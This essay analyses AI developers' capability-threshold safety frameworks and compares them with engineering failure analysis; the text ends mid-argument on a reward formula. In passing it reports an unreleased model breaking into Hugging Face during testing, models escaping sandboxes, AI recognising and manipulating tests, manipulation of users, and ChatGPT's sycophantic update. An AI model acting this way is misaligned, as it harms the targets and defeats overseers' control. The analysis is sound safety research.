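The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify and list any other systemic risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They then examine possible sources of these risks, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access people give it.

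California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their capability thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the loss: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The loss must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The risk of a model contributing to a hundred deaths in some other way falls outside the definition.

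Both documents cover loss of control, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that neither defines it completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

| Feared development | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | No | Studied, no threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
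| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of lost control | No |
| AI that evades or undermines control | Yes | Studied, no threshold | Tentatively | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only chemical and biological weapons appear in every column without a qualification. Anthropic's list omits cyberattacks, but the company may still address them elsewhere, since it handles legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate documents and has other policies on misuse. Even so, three companies with broadly similar products have listed different things as the worst those products might do. Similarly, two engineers who analysed the same car's collision avoidance system each listed hazards that the other had missed.

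### From a feared attack to a safeguard

OpenAI, for example, based its cyber threshold on the fear that a lone attacker could use a model to break into military or industrial systems. Such an attack normally takes rare skill, so OpenAI defined the threshold by that skill. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the Critical level covers models that can find unknown flaws, build working attacks on them, or plan a complete attack on a well-defended target without step-by-step human guidance.

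In the summer of 2026 OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that level, and paused work on it. It then tested the model with public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model develops attacks on software flaws. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

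By then some of the safeguards were already running. Constantin describes a monitoring system that samples every token, the small unit of text a model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It increases the computing needed by about 20 per cent. OpenAI had applied it since 7 August whenever Astra used software tools, and also required it in an important stage of training for its more capable models. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

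In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gives another reason for the new monitoring besides Astra. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring that model, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. If a capability rating determines when a safeguard starts, a rating that is too low makes the safeguard start too late.

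### The entry as a line on a worksheet

The cyber threshold can go into an FMEA table beside the burst hydraulic line from the imaginary car.

| Worksheet column | Burst brake line | OpenAI's cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Brake | The model |
| Failure mode | Applies no force | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided |
| Cause | Burst hydraulic line | None given |
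| Effect | Nobody can stop the car | Attack on military or industrial systems |
| Severity | 10 | Extreme, as for every entry on the list |
| Occurrence | 2 | No score |
| Detection | 2 | Benchmarks and expert assessments, but no score |
| Cut-off for action | A risk priority number of 100, or a high action priority | The High and Critical levels |
| Remedy | A second hydraulic line | Monitoring and restricted access |

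The table is fairly easy to fill in, so the two kinds of list do resemble each other. In both, someone names an undesirable condition of one item, traces it to a harm, checks for it, and acts if it passes a set threshold. The columns that match poorly are more informative.

The cause column is empty because the ability comes from the same general training that makes the model good at ordinary programming, not from a defect. A carmaker can often deal with a failure by removing its cause, for example by sealing a connector against water. An AI developer can try something similar by changing how it trains a model, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions as an option for weapons-related abilities. But OpenAI wants to keep much of the cyber skill because network defenders can use it too, and argues that such models should help them fix flaws before attackers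 find them.

A dangerous capability is therefore not a hazard in the engineers' sense either, any more than "aircraft in flight" is. With cyber skills, for example, the hazard arises when safeguards are too weak to prevent harm and either someone who would misuse the model's skills can use them or the model uses them unprompted.

A capability threshold serves the same purpose as an FMEA cut-off, but developers don't multiply ordinal scores to decide whether a model has reached Critical. They settle severity earlier, when they decide what belongs on the list. This avoids a flaw in FMEA scoring, which can rank a total loss of braking below worn pads. However, the list gives no guidance on likelihood. How often releasing Astra would lead to a cyberattack depends on how many people would try, what they could already do without it, and how well the filters work, and the framework has no score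 that combines these factors.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply even when they are numerical. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of 2 that its research threshold requires. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within a few hundredths, so the number gives a false impression of precision. A company using an FMEA cut-off of 100 has the same problem with a failure that scores 98, but it can examine the failure directly.

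Evaluations match the detection column least well. An FMEA detection score estimates how likely a planned check is to miss a failure, while an evaluation is the check itself. An equivalent score would estimate how often an evaluation misses an ability the model has. The frameworks contain no such figure, though the developers know they need one. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its policy also warns that AI may become increasingly able to recognise a test and manipulate it, which a hydraulic line on a test rig cannot do.

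### Where failure analysis does fit

An AI model may have no specification for most of what it does, but its safeguards have specifications. For example, a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons fails when someone gets such a request past it. Engineers can list the ways this can happen, estimate how often it happens, and improve the weakest part.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of defence against weapons-related misuse: access controls that vary with the user, real-time filters, slower analysis of finished conversations, and a procedure for closing loopholes once they are found. The company intended each layer to catch what the earlier ones had missed. An FMEA team would recognise this arrangement and the temptation to score each layer's failures leniently because another layer should catch them. As with the car's radar and its driver, that reasoning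 fails if one cause defeats several layers at once. For example, a request disguised as a harmless chemistry question might get past both the real-time filters and the later analysis.

Developers test these layers much as a carmaker tests a part. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outside participants in its reward schemes between April and September 2026, and concluded that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding them. The comparison is some evidence of how easily the filters can be beaten, but it doesn't test whether biological weapons were the right thing to filter for.

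### Working backward from harm

Unlike FMEA, capability lists usually start with the harm. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic starts with an outbreak at least as bad as COVID-19. It treats a shortage of experts as the main obstacle to causing one deliberately, so the capability to test for is whatever would make those experts unnecessary. A fault tree analyst would reason in much the same way. SB 53 also starts with deaths and damage.

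This makes the lists better than an FMEA worksheet at including harm from working equipment, such as the protection system at Moerdijk. A team can ask what could help someone start an epidemic without assuming that anything is broken.

But the lists are only partly top-down. Once the developer has named a capability, most of the testing is of the model alone, much as an engineer might test a valve outside the system it belongs to. An analyst using STPA would also ask who controls access to the model, what those people believe about it, and what feedback they get. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage partly addresses this, since it depends on whether people rely heavily on the model and whether they have given it access to sensitive assets, which testers cannot tell from the model alone. A company could cross that threshold by giving the model more access, without changing the model itself.

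### The case for lists

Astra is a good example for defenders of lists. OpenAI published its cyber threshold in April 2025, well over a year before it had a model that reached it. When the threshold became relevant, the company stopped work on a major product and accepted monitoring that used a fifth more computing power. A general promise to be careful might have had the same effect, but it would have been easier to argue away.

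OpenAI kept control of the decision despite its advance commitment. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical. The protections may have been adequate, but OpenAI judged them itself and had an interest in selling the model.

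Published lists also give lawmakers something to build on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. A regulator can check whether a company ran the tests it promised far more easily than whether the company thought hard enough about what might go wrong.

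Lists are only partly testable. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one of its thresholds. It commits to the wording of the threshold in advance and chooses the test later, which leaves room for some of the disagreement a list is supposed to prevent.

The remaining argument for concentrating on a few extreme harms is that effort is scarce. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes that year's revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". By contrast, a team working through an FMEA worksheet with hundreds of lines may spend as long on brake pads as on brakes. The narrower focus is sensible if the developer has chosen the right harms.

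### How items get onto the list

Critics from safety engineering doubt that developers have a good way of choosing which risks to list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the industry's emerging practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. In the established process, a team defines the system's intended uses, its boundaries and the people it affects before looking for sources of risk. This order is hard to follow for a general system because its developers cannot list its uses, but a developer that starts with familiar dangers has no record of what it considered and left out.

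Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their frameworks. Safety engineers build a safety case throughout a system's life, starting with a search for hazards. Feakins and colleagues find that in the research on AI safety cases, a developer tends instead to argue at the end that its tests found no dangerous ability. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

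The complaint that developers do not explain their choices is only partly fair. Anthropic does not describe how it arrived at its four thresholds, but it requires each of its risk reports to give the criteria it used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misaligned models, one of which is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The argument for that claim takes up about two of the more than 60 pages on misaligned models. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the proportion suggests that the company put far more work into assessing the dangers it had named than into checking for others.

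OpenAI has also published criteria, under which it tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. These criteria are reasonable for judging candidates but don't help anyone find them, whereas an FMEA analyst can work from a parts list and an STPA analyst from a control structure. A developer with only OpenAI's criteria could apply them perfectly to every capability suggested in a meeting and still miss one that nobody suggested. The EU Code comes closest to filling this gap because it gives signatories broad types of harm and sources of risk to work through, although a heading as wide as "society as a whole" leaves most of the thinking to the analyst.

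The requirement that a risk be measurable also excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. This keeps the list testable, which is half of the defenders' case, but the excluded dangers may well be as grave as those on the main list. OpenAI does study some of them without setting thresholds, including the danger that models undermine their own safeguards.

### How much of the criticism of FMEA applies

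The entries in capability lists describe a model working well, so these lists mostly avoid the best-known criticism of failure lists, which is that they miss accidents in which every part works. Capability lists also avoid the defects of the risk priority number. Their thresholds need judgement, and people will disagree about words such as "significantly", but that disagreement is not hidden behind false arithmetic.

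The criticism that FMEA considers causes one at a time partly applies to dangerous-capability lists. Developers rate each capability separately, although Anthropic recognises one interaction, in that it expects automated AI research could make all its other listed threats develop very quickly. Four entries make only six pairs, so a team could examine them all in an afternoon, which would be impossible with 200 failure modes. But the team could not examine every pairing of a listed capability with an unlisted one, because there are countless unlisted capabilities. Whether the generality of these systems makes that gap impossible to close is a separate question.

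The criticism that best fits dangerous-capability lists is that the analyst studies a part in isolation. Threats can come from monitoring results that reach staff too late, or from reviewers who have stopped reading the code they approve, and neither is an ability of a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues that model-focused assurance does not reveal such properties, and recommends analysing the wider system as well as testing the model. The Hugging Face incident supports that view, because the model's skill contributed to it, but so did OpenAI's mistaken estimate of that skill and the resulting lack of monitoring.

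The companies make modest claims about completeness. Anthropic states that its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and concentrates on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. An engineer can likewise reasonably use FMEA to check only a car's brakes, but a manager would be wrong to treat the finished worksheet as proof that the whole car is safe. SB 53 could encourage a similar mistake because it makes a short list of feared events the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The EU Code guards against this better by requiring companies to look beyond the four risks it names.

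## Whether generality creates risks that no capability list can name

Someone who thinks capability lists have a deeper flaw than a few missing entries can argue as follows:

1. A generally capable system can do tasks that nobody has listed.
2. Some of those tasks lead to severe losses.
3. Safeguards tied to a list act only on what is on the list.
4. Such safeguards can therefore miss severe losses.

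The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest, since it would be true of any list with a single gap. The endless number of possible tasks doesn't prove the more worrying claim that there will always be gaps. A short list can cover endless cases, just as a law against poisoning people covers poisons nobody has invented yet.

A list with the single entry "anything that could cause a severe loss" would leave nothing out, but testers couldn't use it because they need to know what to ask the model to do. This section therefore examines the claim that no list specific enough to test can name all the severe risks in advance.

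### Breadth, transfer and sustained work

People use "generality" for at least three properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do now. Transfer is the ability to apply a skill to a new kind of task, as when a mathematician takes up code-breaking. Sustained independent work means completing a long job without someone directing each step. A program that spends a week analysing one chess position does sustained independent work but lacks breadth and transfer.

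Each property makes listing difficult. Breadth means there is a lot to list. Transfer means an ability may appear after the developer has written the list, in a field the developer wasn't thinking about. With sustained work, a model can combine abilities that testers have examined only one at a time.

### Code-breaking as an unlisted ability

Code-breaking is a recent example of transfer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in HAWK, a candidate US standard for signing digital messages. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw. The model took about 60 hours, working with a researcher who did not specialize in the relevant mathematics. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67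 million. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the discovery did no harm.

According to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier. They had since begun to solve open problems in pure mathematics, and the company sees the attack on HAWK as an application of the same abilities.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy mentions code-breaking. OpenAI's cyber threshold is broader and arguably covers it, but a broad threshold does not guarantee the right test. Mythos had earlier found programming errors in cryptographic software, whereas the flaw in HAWK was in the mathematics itself. A model could do well on a test of software attacks such as ExploitBench and be bad at finding mathematical weaknesses, or the other way round.

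HAWK was only a candidate, but on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027. They are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

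### Abilities that look harmless one at a time

A list can also miss a danger when every ability involved is on it. Imagine a theft with four steps: finding a weak point in a company's defences, writing a message that fools an employee, getting into the accounts, and moving the money out unnoticed. If the theft fails whenever one step fails, and the model succeeds at each step with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the theft is

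$$P = p^4$$

The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in three attempts, assuming that a failed attempt does not alert the company.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole theft | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 99% |

From the second row to the third, the score on each step rises by less than a fifth, but the chance of completing the theft doubles. A tester who looked only at separate steps would see steady progress and might not expect that doubling.

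If the developer's threshold is 0.97 on any one step, a model that scores 0.95 on all four stays below it but completes the theft 81 per cent of the time. Another model that scores 0.98 on one step and 0.3 on the other three crosses the threshold, although it would complete the theft less than 3 per cent of the time. The developer would therefore put its strongest safeguards on the model that is less likely to complete the theft.

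The effect grows with the length of the job. A model that completes each step with probability 0.95 has about an even chance of finishing 13 steps in a row. Raising that probability to 0.99 gives it about the same chance of finishing 69.

Real steps are not independent. A model that understands the target well will probably do better at every step, which makes overall success more likely than the formula predicts. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes will also do better. A model that scores 0.95 on three steps and 0.1 on the fourth would succeed alone about 9 per cent of the time, but a human accomplice who could reliably do the fourth step would raise that to about 86 per cent. Testing the model alone would not reveal the higher rate.

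A developer can deal with a combination by listing the whole job as one ability. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks does this for planning a complete attack. Testers then have to run the whole job, which is slower and more expensive than testing the parts, and somebody must first think of the job. These are serious practical difficulties, but they do not show that a list could never include the danger.

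### Harm from ordinary use

A third kind of risk that a capability list can miss involves no dangerous ability in the usual sense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over their societies through the ordinary use of AI, without a sudden jump in what models can do or any model seeking power.

Their argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because all three have always needed human work. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money, which they have mainly because somebody needs their labour.

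If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Less money will then go to workers, and a state that gets most of its taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich this way can spend money to change laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces, and a harsher one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They think it could end in human extinction.

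In this story, people ask a model to choose a supplier, draft a contract or approve a loan, and a safety filter shouldn't block any of these requests. A developer could list the underlying ability, perhaps as "can replace most office workers at a competitive cost", much as Anthropic has done for its own researchers. But customers pay for the ability to do ordinary work well. The danger depends on how many employers use that ability, who receives the profits and how governments respond, and testers can't learn any of that from the model.

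The usual safeguards would not help much either. Protecting a model from theft does not affect how paying customers use it. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), managing this risk depends mostly on how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are still met.

Comparing each model with the one before it can hide this kind of harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often measure the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds a little risk, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

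The scenario is speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the idea, finds that this and similar accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Governments could also tax AI profits and share them out, although Kulveit and colleagues think this would take redistribution on an unprecedented scale. No society has run without human labour, so nobody can check their account against a past case. Even if they are wrong about where the process ends, they may be right that some severe harms would come from widespread use rather than from any ability that a tester could single out. This is the only one of the three kinds of miss that a longer or better-worded list of capabilities could not fix.

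### Whether catastrophes share a few routes

A defender of short lists can argue that there are only a few routes to catastrophe, even if the possible tasks are endless. Killing thousands of people takes a weapon, control of dangerous machinery, or the cooperation of many other people. Entries for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation cover those routes, and an entry for evading human control covers cases where the model itself is the attacker. A model with an unforeseen skill would still have to use one of these routes to do harm on that scale.

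This is a strong reply for sudden attacks, and it explains why the developers' lists overlap so much. But developers disagree about the routes. For example, they treat manipulation and cyberattacks differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because it considers research on these dangers still immature. If there are only a few routes, some of these companies have left one out or are dealing with it elsewhere.

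The reply also depends on which losses count. A flaw in widely used cryptography could expose the private data of billions of people without killing anyone, and stakeholders have to decide whether that is a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any of the listed routes. A developer that defines catastrophe more narrowly can more easily claim that a short list covers every way of causing one.

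### Whether safeguards reach beyond the list

Some safeguards also protect against risks that are not on the list. A filter for biological weapons is narrow, but tight security around a model's weights makes the whole model harder to steal, including abilities nobody knows about. OpenAI's token-by-token monitoring of Astra could in principle detect problems unrelated to cyberattacks.

The trigger is still narrow. If a model became dangerous in some other area while scoring low on the three that OpenAI tracks, the company's thresholds would not set off the broad safeguards. Whether that is likely depends on how closely the listed abilities rise and fall with the unlisted ones. (Some developers and regulators also use general measures of ability or computing power as triggers, which is a partial remedy.)

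### Do abilities rise together?

Recent evidence suggests that AI capabilities mostly rise and fall together across models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public ranking from July 2026 to compare 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The subjects included academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77 per cent of the variation in scores on the professional work benchmarks.

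Other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two older studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

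Part of the pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu tries to remove that trend to test whether particular benchmarks measure anything distinct. A developer looking for a warning should leave it in, because it will affect the next model too. Astra fits the pattern, since OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model had advanced significantly in both programming and cybersecurity.

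A correlation of 0.79 still leaves room for surprises. Suppose an unlisted ability has that correlation with a listed one, and scores on both follow a bell curve. Among models that score exactly the average on the listed ability, the spread of scores on the unlisted one is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.79^2} \approx 0.61$$

of what it is among all models. About one in twenty of these average-looking models would therefore be at least a full standard deviation above average on the unlisted ability. That is a fairly good warning system for one ability. But if there are 100 unlisted abilities, an average-looking model would be unusually strong at about five of them.

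The studies also cover only abilities that somebody has built a test for, and an unlisted danger may well have no test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) shows how a limited set of tests can miss a change. Krakauer added models to the analysis in order of release and checked whether one general factor still explained their scores. On four older benchmarks, one factor explained the scores almost perfectly throughout. When Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, made up of hard science questions, a second dimension that the older four had missed began to appear as models trained to reason at length arrived.

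Krakauer also found that the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on the four older benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. This drop is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated, because the 64 per cent figure is based on only four models and the general factor is still strong in Zhu's newer and much larger sample.

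Even a perfect correlation would not be enough for a reliable warning. A developer would also need to know how good a model has to be at the unlisted task to be dangerous. If models reach that level before they reach the thresholds for the listed abilities, the warning will come too late. For code-breaking, the most informative sign was probably progress in research mathematics, which none of the three leading American developers lists.

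Finally, the correlations concern what models can do, and much less is known about what they tend to do. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a study that ranked six models by how often they manipulated people in each of six test environments. The average correlation between rankings from different environments was only 0.055. Six models is a small sample, but a developer who found that a model rarely manipulated people in one environment would have learned almost nothing about its behaviour in the others. Some lists include manipulation or evasion of control, and these risks depend partly on a model's tendencies, so good behaviour on the listed tests is poor evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

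### Would a duty to look close the gap?

Developers could promise to search for unlisted risks. The cryptography findings show that searching can work. Researchers at both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, told the US government promptly, and gave defenders time to react. Anthropic also worked with academics to build CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing how well models can break them. Developers can now add this previously unlisted ability to their lists and test for it.

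Few developers have promised to search in this way. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent on commitments to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that their testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 described a process for finding them.

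These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. The study also predates the current version of Anthropic's policy. The clearest counterexample is the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, which included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on the company's own research, academics, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Consulting these groups is sensible, but it helps only if one of them has already noticed the risk.

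A written duty would be an improvement, and companies that sign the EU Code of Practice already have one. How much it would achieve depends on the cost and difficulty of searching. Besides attacking HAWK, Mythos improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Each result cost about $100,000 in computing, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking the AES attack. At those rates, a similar search of 1,000 specialised fields would cost about $100 million and take around 160 years of researchers' time. A leading developer could afford the computing, but the researchers would be much harder to find. Many fields would be easier to check than cryptography, and models can do some of the checking, so the time needed could be far lower.

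A failed search is also hard to interpret. At first Mythos did not seriously attempt the AES problem, because it treated improvement as impossible. It made progress only after a researcher told it several times to look for something new and difficult. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. When testers check for a listed ability, they know what success looks like and can keep trying. In an open-ended search, failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester prompted it badly, or that the tester looked in the wrong field.

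Searching can be dangerous as well. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that during testing, models from OpenAI and other leading developers have escaped safeguards and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

A duty to search would therefore shrink the gap for unlisted abilities and dangerous combinations, perhaps by a lot, but nobody could say when the search was finished. Developers could use the overlap between two independent searches to roughly estimate how much remained to be found. Searching the model would not help with gradual disempowerment, though. Someone would have to watch wages, tax revenues and who makes decisions, which a model developer is poorly placed to do.

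### Where the analogy with engineering stops

The engineers' evidence, such as the Moerdijk explosion, is about interactions among parts with narrow jobs. The argument from generality is about a single part whose job has no fixed limits, and that problem can exist with very few interactions, as when a model answers one person's questions in a locked room. A chemical plant has many interactions but no generality. The accidents at Moerdijk and on Mars are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that capability lists miss anything.

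Connecting the two problems requires assuming that what a general model can do depends heavily on its surroundings, including its tools, its instructions, the people using it and other models. If that is true, many unlisted abilities are unlisted interactions, and the engineers' experience becomes relevant.

The premise holds for long and difficult work. Mythos attacked HAWK as several copies working together, with access to mathematical software and published research. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. A single copy without tools might have got nowhere, so the ability came partly from the collaboration and the tools. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that the capabilities of such systems depend on context, prompting, tools and the other systems they work with.

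The engineers' criticism of capability lists applies less to abilities that are dangerous without tools. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in an ordinary chat window. Capability lists handle these abilities best, because testing the model alone reveals most of the danger. The criticism therefore applies more strongly as people use models less for answering questions and more for carrying out long jobs with tools.

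Even then, the AI problem is harder than Shell's. Shell had drawings of its reactor and a list of everything that went into it, but nobody has a similar record of everything customers will connect to a general model, because they keep connecting it to new things after its release. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this open-endedness strains methods that engineers developed for systems with clear boundaries.

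The engineers' remedy may also apply less well to AI than their criticism does. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to show how control can be lost even when each AI works exactly as its developers trained it to. But they analyse only a simple control loop, leaving out systems with several AI agents, AI that modifies itself, and systems with no overall controller. They also say it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI with human-level general intelligence. The economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no overall controller, so its harm, which is the hardest to put on a capability list, is also hard to model as a control structure.

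On the other hand, engineers have long worked with parts whose functions are open-ended. A computer can run any program, and engineers make it safe by deciding which program it runs and what it is connected to, rather than by listing everything it could calculate. People are generally capable too. A bank limits which accounts a clerk can access and has someone else approve large payments, without listing every fraud the clerk might invent.

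These precedents are encouraging but imperfect. A general model takes instructions from whoever is using it, unlike a braking controller, whose program engineers choose and test. Thousands of copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a dishonest or mistaken clerk is only one person. Still, the bank's method works without anyone naming the ability in advance. If a model cannot send a payment without a person's approval, it cannot empty an account on its own, whatever skills it has learned, unless it can deceive that person or get around the restriction.

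## Starting from unacceptable losses instead of capabilities

A bank that requires a second person to approve large payments has started from a loss it won't accept, the disappearance of its customers' money. The dangerous state is therefore money leaving an account without the owner's permission, and the second approval is there to prevent it. The bank needs to ask which abilities matter only after it has identified this state and set the rule. A clerk, a thief or an AI model might bypass the rule by deceiving the approver, forging the approval or breaking the encryption on the bank's messages.

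Developers who use capability lists also have a harm in mind, but they tie their strongest safeguards to an ability and apply them when a model reaches a threshold. A losses-first analysis ties safeguards to the hazard, so they apply whatever ability might cause it, including one that nobody has listed.

### The case for listing losses first

The capabilities of general AI systems change every few months, but people's objections to death, injury, theft and ruin have changed far less. Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook lists eight example losses, including the loss of sensitive information. No language model could break a serious cipher then, but an analyst who asked what state would lead to that loss could have written "someone can read protected data without permission". That description covers stolen passwords, programming errors and the mathematical weaknesses that AI models found in 2026.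 Meta applies the same reasoning in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a safety policy built around catastrophic outcomes, which Meta calls "more stable and enduring" than capabilities.

Losses are also easier to list. Leveson and Thomas suggest naming everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and listing the loss of each thing they value. For example, patients value their health, so loss of health goes on the list. This takes no technical knowledge, so a doctor or a parent can check the list and point out what is missing. Few doctors or parents could judge whether a developer has set its cyberattack threshold at the right level.

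Young and Leveson (2014) make a similar argument about computer security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*. Security analysts often begin by trying to work out who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do. Young and Leveson would begin with the services that must keep running, then look for weaknesses in the system that could interrupt those services. They expect these weaknesses to be far fewer than the threats, but they give no count.

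One of their examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged industrial centrifuges. The control system's estimate of the centrifuges' speed was too low, so it commanded them to speed up when they were already at their maximum. A separate device that limited their speed could have protected them from the worm, a broken sensor or a careless operator, without its designer having to anticipate the worm.

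### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The case is a useful test because the model had gained no obviously dangerous ability.

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several measures called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI combined this signal with other changes, including some meant to make better use of fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations.

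Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable of two replies, so a signal based on their preferences can reward flattery.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose *P* is the main signal's score for a reply, *U* is the score for user approval, and *w* is the share of the total weight that approval gets. The reply's reward is

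$$R = (1 - w)P + wU$$

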